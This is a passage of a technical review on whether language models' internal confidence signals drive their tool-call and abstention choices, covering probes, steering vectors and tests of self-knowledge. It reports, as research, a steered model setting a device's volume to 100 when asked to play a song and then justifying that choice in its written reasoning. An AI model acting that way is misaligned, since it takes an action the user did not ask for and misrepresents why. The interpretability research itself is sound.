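The study does add some evidence for a gap between signal and action. When GPT-OSS-20B worked through the tasks, it omitted about a third of the calls in the reference solutions. The probe indicated a need in about 75% of those cases, close to the 74% rate for all test-set steps that required a call. For steps that didn't require one, the rate was 23%.

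### How the prompt moves the action probability

If need only weakly influences the action probability, something else must affect it. The measurements by Gong and colleagues described earlier suggest that the template for writing calls and the verb in the request both do. The template has an effect only when the prompt also contains a suitable task, since empty messages and unrelated questions didn't lead to calls.

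To study the choice itself, they built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed only in one verb, such as "write" a function versus "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which changing the verb switched the model's first token from the start of a tool call to ordinary text. Because of this selection, the pairs can't be used to estimate how often one verb decides the choice, but they can be used to trace what happens inside the model when it does.

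They first copied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt from the "write" version into the "discuss" version. At layer 24, this produced a call on every held-out pair. They then averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{write}} - h_i^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

Adding this *tool-call vector* to the hidden state made the model call the tool on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented every call on the "write" prompts. After rescaling, the vector had the same effect on requests for web searches, database queries and emails. In long conversations from τ²-Bench, adding it produced a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have written text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the choices.

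The analysis suggests that the prompt already favors a tool call, "write" largely leaves that tendency unchanged, and "discuss" activates features that suppress it. With five of these features disabled, out of about 655,000 in the layers examined, the model called the tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts. In six other models, suppression also contributed more to the vector than activation did.

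A high action probability may thus mean only that nothing in the request suppressed the prompt's default. This could help explain why Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the problems it could solve alone, although Gong and colleagues did not test that case. It also means a call probability of 0.85 under one prompt isn't comparable with 0.85 under another. To test whether the probability follows need, a researcher should keep the prompt fixed and vary only how well the model can answer unaided.

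### Choices that a probe can read before the written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they act, which might bring the choice into line with need. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested how much of the choice is predictable before the reasoning starts. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether the model would call a tool. The probes read the hidden state just before the first reasoning token, at several points during the reasoning, and at its end.

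Before any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 at the end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time. If the model called tools at the 57% rate that one benchmark requires, two unrelated predictions at that rate would agree about half the time. The early state is therefore informative, but the reasoning could still change the outcome on a substantial minority of requests.

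The researchers also steered the models with a vector from the hidden state before reasoning, much as Gong and colleagues did. At the highest strength, it turned between 21% and 79% of direct replies into calls and between 11% and 58% of calls into direct replies. A vector from an unrelated true/false task changed none of the models' choices.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem in its reasoning but then concluded that it should set the volume to 100. In its written reasoning, the model often justified the steered choice instead of correcting it. But the steering continued while the model wrote, so it could have influenced the reasoning directly. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the state before reasoning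 determines the choice by itself.

A choice can also be predictable before the model has made it. Some requests in these benchmarks come with no suitable tool, or no tools at all, so anyone who reads the prompt can predict that the model probably won't make a call. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) makes this point about choices between refusing and complying. Later reasoning rarely changed the early choice there either, but the paper notes that some prompts are so clear that the choice is trivial.

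When the prompt reveals less about the choice, probes may not be able to detect it until much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose between acting and abstaining. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, its probes had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, close to the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text, but they reached 0.976 at the end.

Such a late rise is ambiguous, because a probe just before a word may only be detecting that word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed Qwen3.5-4B at points where it was about to mention a wrong candidate but eventually gave the right answer. The probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. With Qwen3-8B on exam questions,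 however, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention.

This concern applies strongly to probes at the end of the reasoning, where the next token may open a tool call. It applies less to the early probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues, because the next token there begins the reasoning whatever the model does later.

An action probability measured after the reasoning has a similar problem. If $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is one possible piece of reasoning, the overall probability of a call is

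$$P(\text{call} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{call} \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model reasons about the same question ten times, deciding to search in six runs and to answer directly in four. The probability of a search call is 0.99 after a decision to search and 0.01 after a decision to answer. The overall probability of a search is about 0.60, but any single run would show 99% confidence in the action the model had just decided on. If all ten runs had led to a search, a single run would show the same 0.99. To tell a settled choice from a nearly even one, a researcher would have to sample the reasoning several times and count how often the model searches.

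## Whether models act on their own confidence

A score can predict which of a model's answers are right without affecting what the model does. In the tool experiments of the previous section, probes often detected a need for a tool, but the model answered directly anyway. To show that a model uses its confidence, researchers have to measure the confidence separately from the choice, and ideally change it to see whether the choice changes. The most thorough tests of this kind concern the choice between answering and abstaining, which is similar to the choice between answering and looking up.

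### Forced answers and the option to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Next-80B and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They used 1,000 hard factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and gave each four possible answers.

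In Phase 1, the models had to pick an answer option, so their confidence couldn't already reflect a decision to abstain. Answer confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75.

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. The researchers then modeled the probability of abstaining as

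$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,C + \beta_D\,D)$$

where $C$ is the confidence from Phase 1 and $D$ is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The *implied threshold* is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Abstained | Right, of those answered | Implied threshold |
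|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |

The fourth column is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers in the paper, whose text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen. GPT-4o's threshold of 77% is also uncertain, because the coefficients reported for a regression with confidence as the only predictor (2.746 and −4.871) put it at 56%.

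Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions with a standardized effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, of how easily Wikipedia searches found related text, or of any feature of the wording. However, the control for wording was rather weak, because its ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in a small text-encoding model's representations of the questions. The models could still have responded to cues that it missed.

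GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence. Abstaining on more than half the questions raised its accuracy by only 5.4 points. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 82%. Something other than confidence must have influenced many of the choices. In Gemma, the hidden state just before the Phase 1 answer still predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for token-based and verbal confidence. They don't know what the extra information is.

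### Steering Gemma's hidden states

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2 and calculated a margin for each, the confidence in the best answer minus the confidence in abstaining:

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

The steering vector was the difference between Gemma's average hidden state at the end of the prompt on 25 questions with high margins and its average on 25 with low margins. This vector was added or subtracted while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

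Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, this rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. This shows that something along the steering vector's direction affects whether Gemma abstains.

The vector may not represent confidence in the answer. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the researchers built the vector partly from the behavior they wanted to explain. Confidence in abstaining averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group. A vector that only made Gemma more or less inclined to pick option 5, the option to abstain, could have had the same effect.

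The researchers used a *mediation analysis* to split the effect of steering between two routes. Steering can shift confidence from abstaining to the answers, which they measured as the change in $m$, and it can also change how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the total effect to the first route and 26.2% to the second.

However, the analysis can't separate confidence in an answer from a preference for option 5. Gemma decoded greedily, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was the most probable, which is when $m$ was negative. Any intervention that changed whether Gemma abstained therefore had to change $m$, even if it only raised the score of the token "5".

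The accuracy figures also suggest that the vector is only loosely connected to what Gemma knows. Under the strongest low-confidence steering, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If steering didn't change the answers themselves, Gemma was right on about 51% of the questions it answered only under high-confidence steering, so the low-confidence steering made it withhold many answers that were nearly as reliable as those it gave.

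In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu and colleagues steered models from one tool to another and compared their steering direction with one that only raised the score of the target tool's name. In the middle layers of three models, the steering direction switched more calls, so it did more than raise that score. The same control for the token "5" would make the abstention result easier to interpret.

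### Instructed thresholds

Phase 4 changed the policy instead of the hidden states. The prompt told the models to silently estimate the probability that their answer was right and to choose option 5 if the estimate was below a threshold $T$. Each question was paired with each of eleven thresholds, from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the threshold and on its confidence from Phase 1, with standardized effects of 1.03 and 1.09. When the researchers instead used its confidence in the best answer from Phase 4 itself, the threshold added little, because that confidence already reflected the instruction. For the same reason, a researcher who wants to know whether a model searches when it is unsure should measure its answer confidence in a prompt that offers no search tool.

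GPT-4o didn't follow the instruction very precisely. With confidence $C$ in percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

If a model had accurate confidence and followed the instruction, the threshold at which it abstained half the time, $T_{50}$, would equal its confidence, $C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Raising the threshold by ten points improved the accuracy of its answers by only about 1.1 points. The weight on confidence was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

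Gemma's result depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can evidently follow the threshold instruction, but it may not appear to when the instruction is worded differently.

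### Where a lookup differs from an abstention

In Phase 4, the prompt described option 5 as asking an "oracle LLM" for advice. This resembled a lookup, except that choosing it carried no penalty and the model never received any advice. A real lookup uses resources and can fail, which changes what the model needs to know when deciding whether to look something up.

If abstaining has a fixed value, one threshold on $q$, the chance that the unaided answer is right, works for every question. The earlier calculation also gave a single threshold for lookups, but only because it assumed every lookup was equally likely to succeed. In practice, the chance that a lookup succeeds, $r$, varies from question to question.

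Suppose again that a right answer scores 1 and a search subtracts 0.1, and take two questions with a $q$ of 0.4. The first concerns a well-documented event and has an $r$ of 0.95, so searching has an expected score of 0.85 and the model should search. The second concerns a poorly documented detail. Its $r$ is only 0.3, which lowers the expected score of searching to 0.2, and the model should answer from memory. Even a model that acted perfectly on its answer confidence alone would make the same choice for both questions.

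*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, notes that most approaches address whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in what the tool returns. Another survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), notes that a model's confidence that it needs a call can be too high while its confidence in the final answer is too low, or the reverse, in which case no single correction fixes both.

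The multiple-choice format is another difference. In Gemma, the hidden state at the end of the question, before the options appeared, contained almost no information about either token-based or verbal confidence. The confidence arose as the model processed the options. Open questions to a chatbot don't come with four candidate answers, so a model choosing between searching and answering at its first token may have less information on which to base the choice. It probably has some, since Sun and colleagues could partly predict the need for a tool at that point.

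The *Delegate Game* is closer to a lookup. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. The prompt showed how the teammate had done on earlier questions, so the models could estimate its chance of success. Nearly all models delegated more to a better teammate, although some hardly ever delegated, even to one with a perfect record.

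Ackerman then tested whether the models delegated the questions they were likely to get wrong, after controlling for visible features such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between not delegating a question and having answered it correctly in an earlier test was at most 0.3. For models that return token probabilities, the correlation between the decision to delegate and the uncertainty of the earlier answer reached almost 0.5. The models' use of their own confidence was thus modest and varied with the question set, and they often relied more on visible signs of difficulty. Delegating also carried no penalty, so even this game leaves out the drawbacks of a lookup.

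### Statistical decision confidence

These studies treat token probabilities as a measure of confidence because they predict correctness. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested something more specific, whether answer logits behave as confidence should in a theory from neuroscience called *statistical decision confidence*. Suppose an observer must say which of two patches has the higher contrast. The true difference is $\Delta$, but the observer receives only a noisy version of it:

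$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The sign of $d$ determines the choice. Its size determines how likely the choice is to be right, since a large $d$ is unlikely to have the wrong sign. For a model choosing between answers A and B, the researchers used the logit difference $\text{LD} = \ell_A - \ell_B$ in place of $d$. The theory makes four predictions:

- The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A gets stronger.
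- LD rises with the evidence for A.
- When the strength of the evidence is fixed, choices with a larger $|\text{LD}|$ are right more often.
- As the evidence gets stronger, $|\text{LD}|$ rises on right choices and falls on wrong ones.

The two lines in the last prediction move apart in a pattern known as the *folded X*, in which confidence in wrong choices falls as the task gets easier. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising $\Delta$ from 0.5 to 2 increases the average $|d|$ from 1.01 to 2.06 on right choices but reduces it from 0.64 to 0.37 on wrong ones. When the evidence is strong, only large noise can push $d$ past zero and cause an error, and noise that large rarely pushes it much further.

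A model computes the same logits every time it receives the same image, so Kumaran and colleagues changed irrelevant details, such as the exact speckle pattern in each patch, to get variation at a fixed strength of evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results matched all four predictions in tasks about contrast, size and shape. In the contrast task, the slope of $|\text{LD}|$ against the strength of the evidence was +8.08 for right choices and −1.11 for wrong ones. Two Gemma models and Google's Gemini Flash 3 showed the folded X in the visual tasks the researchers analyzed for them, except that Gemma 3 12B's line for wrong choices in the contrast task was flat instead of falling.

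In another task, Qwen had to choose which of two cities had more people, much like a factual question that a model might look up. The folded X appeared here too, but Qwen got only 61.8% right, and $|\text{LD}|$ predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59. The logits can therefore follow the pattern the theory predicts and still be too noisy to show which answers need checking.

The folded X did not appear in questions about blurred scenes with several objects, although answers with a larger $|\text{LD}|$ were still right more often at a given level of blur. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this against the theory, because it makes no clear prediction about blur, which removes evidence without favoring either answer.

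The results show that LD contains the information needed to work out how likely a choice is to be right, but not that the model works this out. LD determines both the choice and the confidence, so all four patterns follow if LD is just the evidence plus well-behaved noise. The researchers acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a probability of being right from the raw strength of the evidence.

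They also checked whether Qwen acted on the signal. After each contrast judgment, they told it to withhold its answer unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it kept were right, compared with 92.2% overall. $|\text{LD}|$ predicted these decisions with an AUROC of 0.840, slightly better than the actual difference in contrast did (0.796).

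Qwen withheld too many answers for its policy to be called near-optimal, as Kumaran and colleagues do. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, so under the 60% rule it should have given most of them. Its decisions matched those of a simple cutoff on $|\text{LD}|$ in 91.6% of trials, but two unrelated policies that each withheld 87.7% of answers would match in about 78%. If the cutoff allowed as many answers as Qwen gave, it would allow only about two-thirds of the ones Qwen gave.

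### Commitment and correctness

Verbal confidence seems more closely tied to what a model does next than token probabilities are. In the four-phase study, it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Yet it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

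Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up. Models answered a question and rated their confidence without knowing what would come next. They then saw their answer again and chose whether to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or to reply "I don't know." For each confidence score, Kumaran calculated

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

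A positive value means that the score predicts the model's later choice better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The table covers four models without written-out reasoning, each on two question sets. The median in the last row excludes one case in which the model gave nearly every answer a score of 100.

| Confidence score | AUROC for correctness | Median $\Delta_{DT}$ |
|---|---|---|
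| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Verbal, in words such as "likely" | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Verbal, from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |

Token probabilities predicted correctness better than verbal confidence did, and they predicted commitment about as well as they predicted correctness.

A positive gap can arise simply because a model commits whenever its verbal confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.7. Verbal confidence then predicts commitment perfectly, even if it estimates correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from token probabilities what they shared with verbal confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69)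 and commitment (0.63).

This is good evidence that verbal confidence reflects more than an estimate of correctness. Some of the difference could come from the format, because the model is judging an answer it has already given both when it rates its confidence and when it makes the later decision. A general tendency to approve or doubt finished answers would affect both judgments, but not the token probabilities from the original answer.

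The gap for verbal confidence also appeared in four reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. But token probabilities lost their advantage in these models. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two, probably because the reasoning has largely determined the answer before the model writes it.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state immediately after its answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was right with only 0.66. Kumaran then took the direction associated with verbal confidence, removed the part it shared with token probabilities, and pushed the hidden states along the remainder towards low confidence. This made the model abstain more often, which showed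 that the state has some influence on the choice. The direction came from answers given before abstaining was an option, so this experiment avoids the circularity in the earlier one on Gemma 3.

If models decide in the same way whether to look something up, they will tend to skip the search when they are confident in an answer, including in many cases where the answer is wrong.

### What hidden states add to token probabilities

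A study from March 2026 had already examined the state just after the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model evaluates its answer automatically, before anyone requests a rating, or only on request. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

The model's later rating changed when the researchers steered the hidden state at the line break after its answer. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, whereas steering at the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. When the researchers replaced the line-break state on a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping states between two high-confidence questions had little effect. The model therefore seems to store an evaluation at the line break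 and retrieve it when prompted for a rating.

Experiments that blocked connections inside the model supported this account. Blocking the direct connections from the question and answer to the last token before the rating changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. Blocking the direct connection from the line break to that token changed the rating in about 21%. This second effect appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the information may also have traveled through the tokens in between.

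The stored evaluation contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variance in verbal confidence, while a probe on the line-break state explained 38.0%. Steering the state just before the answer, from which the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token, did not affect the rating.

The extra information helps predict the rating, but that doesn't make the rating more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for verbal confidence. Given Kumaran's later results, some of what the hidden state adds may be the model's readiness to commit.

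A model that chooses between searching and answering at the first token of its reply can't use this evaluation, because it hasn't written an answer yet. A system that drafts an answer before deciding whether to search, as FLARE does, could read the hidden state after the draft. It would have to generate a draft each time, and the signal might still favor answers the model would defend over correct ones.

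## Whether higher confidence on correct choices shows self-knowledge

A model's confidence can be higher on correct choices than on wrong ones only because that confidence reflects the type of question or the wording of the request. Inferring self-knowledge from this gap requires four premises, each of which an experiment could refute.

1. Confidence is higher on correct choices than on wrong ones. A larger sample in which the gap disappears would refute this, as would an AUROC near 0.5.
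2. "Correct" refers to what this particular model can do. This fails if every model gets the same labels. It is also doubtful if the gap stays just as large when researchers swap in labels based on another model's abilities.
3. Visible features of the questions don't explain the gap. This fails if the gap vanishes among questions of the same type, or if a program that sees only the text can pick out the wrong choices equally well.
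4. The signal influences the choice. This fails if changing the signal leaves the choice as it was.

The SMART experiment supports only the first premise, and only with 50 steps. It doesn't meet the second, because both models got the same labels from GPT-4o. Labels based on each model's own unaided runs, like those of Cheng and colleagues, satisfy the second premise. Testing the last premise requires a signal measured separately from the choice. The steering experiments on Gemma measured such a signal for abstaining, but not for looking things up.

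### A modest and a demanding sense

In a modest sense, a model has self-knowledge if it has a usable signal of its own errors, wherever that signal comes from. A model that fails at long multiplication and uses a calculator for every such problem would qualify, even though anyone could have given it that rule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) objects to calling this self-knowledge, because lowering confidence on questions that look difficult can make a system more reliable without giving it any information about itself. This distinction may not matter to someone who runs a tool-using system, as long as new questions resemble the old ones.

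Self-knowledge in the demanding sense requires information that an outside observer lacks. Philosophers call this *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without watching their own behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of language models, states the corresponding hypothesis that a model, with suitable prompting or training, can use internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behavior alone.

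*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model shows self-knowledge only if it judges itself better than another model could with the same outside information. Its experiment asked models to judge the sampling temperature at which they had just written a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that a different model could also infer the temperature from the same prompt and sentence, and that models had no advantage when judging their own text.

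An intermediate standard for self-knowledge requires the model's confidence to carry information about its abilities that can't be inferred from the question's wording. An observer who had studied the model's past answers might also have that information, so meeting this standard doesn't establish privileged access.

### How two topics can produce the whole gap

Suppose a model faces 100 questions about the latest price of something and 100 about people's lives.

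| Question type | Right choices | Wrong choices | Confidence in every choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest price | 98 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Biography | 65 | 35 | 0.70 |

Mean confidence is 0.87 on the right choices and 0.72 on the wrong ones. AUROC is 0.77, about the same as Ye and colleagues found for G-NLL on tool calls. But within each type of question, right and wrong choices have identical scores, so confidence doesn't help tell them apart and AUROC is 0.5. A program that outputs 0.99 when it finds the words "latest price" and 0.70 otherwise would produce the same results.

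Let $s$ be the confidence score, $c$ the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), $t$ the type of question and $m$ the share of right choices. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$E[s \mid \text{right}] - E[s \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\overbrace{E[\operatorname{Cov}(s, c \mid t)]}^{\text{within types}} + \overbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar{s}_t, \bar{c}_t)}^{\text{between types}}}{m(1-m)}$$

Here $\bar{s}_t$ and $\bar{c}_t$ are the average confidence and the share of right choices for type $t$. The first term is 0. The second is $0.25 \times 0.29 \times 0.33 = 0.024$, and dividing it by $0.815 \times 0.185$ gives 0.16, which is the entire gap before rounding.

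Checking calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, since 0.99 and 0.70 are close to the true rates of 98% and 65%. The score still has some use. Reviewing every choice below 0.9 would catch 35 of the 37 errors, but it would mean going through all 100 biography questions.

Researchers can control for visible features by comparing right and wrong choices within a topic. This works only if the topics are narrow enough. "Biography" is too broad, for example, because it mixes famous people with obscure ones. The control can also hide self-knowledge, because if a model is unusually bad at biographies, its lower confidence on them reflects a fact about itself.

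Researchers can also train a classifier to predict the model's errors from the text of the question. Testing whether adding the model's confidence improves the classifier's predictions is more informative than comparing their AUROCs, because a crude classifier may miss cues that the model uses.

The remaining control uses a second language model to predict the first one's errors. The second model interprets the question about as well as the first but has no access to the first model's internal states. Both models need the same examples of the first model's successes and failures. Otherwise, the one with more information will predict the errors better for that reason alone.

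### How much the question gives away

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) ran the text-only control on Llama-3-8B. They used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many of the answers. A classifier given only this encoder's output predicted the Llama model's errors with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets. One cause was the two-topic problem, which they call the "domain shortcut".

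The effect was largest on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. The table gives AUROCs on the original data and on a version whose test topics don't occur in the training data.

| Predictor of Llama-3-8B's errors on ParaRel | Original | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Question text alone | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Token probability, one-word answers | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 |

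On the original data, the question text alone predicted errors better than the model's token probabilities did. The question text was also enough to achieve most of the hidden-state classifier's high performance on that data. On new topics, the classifier still beat the text by 12 or 13 points, which is reasonable evidence that hidden states contain information beyond what the question text provides.

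Token probabilities performed best when the prompt told the model to answer in a single word. They then predicted errors on new topics with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the text. The instruction probably helps because it makes the first token part of the answer instead of an introductory phrase.

However, keeping the test topics out of the training data only prevents a classifier from learning which topics are hard; it doesn't restrict the comparison to questions within a topic. A raw token probability needs no such training, and if the test still mixes easy and hard topics, part of its AUROC can come from the mixture. Seo and colleagues also estimate self-awareness by subtracting the text-only AUROC from the hidden-state AUROC. On the original ParaRel data, the text-only AUROC is already 83, so even a perfect signal would get only 17 points. The subtraction can therefore make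 self-awareness look small because the questions are easy to sort from their text alone.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared a model's own judgment with the question's text and the judgments of other models. Before each attempt, they asked 20 models whether they could solve the problem. For questions written about Wikipedia passages, they removed the passage and asked whether the model could answer without it, which is very close to asking whether it needs a lookup.

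For one or two typical models per benchmark, they repeated the question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as the model's own judgment. The consensus is the average of all the models' single replies. The text-only classifier used simple features, such as length and the number of digits. The table shows each method's AUROC for predicting whether the model answered correctly.

| Questions and model | Own judgment | Consensus | Question text |
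|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia facts, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Scientific code, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Legal questions, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o's judgments about Wikipedia facts can't come from length or digits, since those features predict nothing there. But the average of the other models' judgments predicted GPT-4o's errors just as well as its own judgments did. Its judgments seem to reflect which questions are hard for language models in general, perhaps because those questions concern obscure subjects. The comparison somewhat favors the average, because averaging removes noise.

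A separate test in the same paper avoids that problem by comparing models in pairs. It measures whether a model that replies that it can solve a problem does better on it than a model that replies that it can't. On the Wikipedia questions, the average correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance was only 0.037, and it disappeared when Moran and Whiting looked only at pairs with similar overall accuracy.

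One mathematics benchmark was an exception, with a correlation of 0.072 that didn't depend on differences in accuracy. The correlation came from pairs of models in which only one had been trained to reason. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. This is a reliable way to find out, but it doesn't help a model decide quickly whether to call a calculator.

These tests used yes/no replies, which discard much of the information in a model's token probabilities. The results are strong evidence against relying on models' descriptions of their own abilities, but weaker evidence about the probabilities themselves.

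### Letting a second model predict the errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers on MMLU were right. When the predictor was given the answer, Qwen predicted more accurately than Llama for both models. Qwen answers more of the questions correctly, so it was presumably better at checking the answers.

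To remove that advantage, the researchers hid the answer and asked only whether a named model would get the question right. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always replied "yes" would be about as accurate as either model. Since neither model beats that baseline, the tie between them can't show whether one has better information. AUROC would be a fairer measure, because always replying "yes" gives an AUROC of 0.5.

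Xiao and colleagues have stronger evidence that a record of past performance is useful. They trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on the results of eight models and compared it with predictors trained on one model each. The shared predictor was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on average, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. Much of what makes an answer likely to be wrong therefore seems to be common to different models. However, these predictors saw the answers, so they could also succeed by spotting mistakes.

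Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful evidence on the other side in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, taken after each model had read a question but before it answered. Each probe predicted whether one of the models would be right, using either that model's own hidden states or another's.

On the full test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states generally predicted its results no better than probes on another model's hidden states. The exception was Gemma on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' results, so they may just represent questions better.

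On about 80% of the factual questions, two models were either both right or both wrong, so a signal of one model's success also predicts the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states then gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but they still gave no advantage on mathematics.

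The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew in deeper ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a particular memory. Models can differ in which facts they have stored, but any model can estimate the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

The effect is small, however. After adding a larger Qwen model, the researchers reported each advantage both in AUROC and as a share of the distance to a perfect score, which is enough to calculate the AUROCs themselves. On the factual questions where models disagreed, with the best layer for each probe, probes on the three smaller models' own states had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59, compared with about 0.48 to 0.55 for the outside probes.

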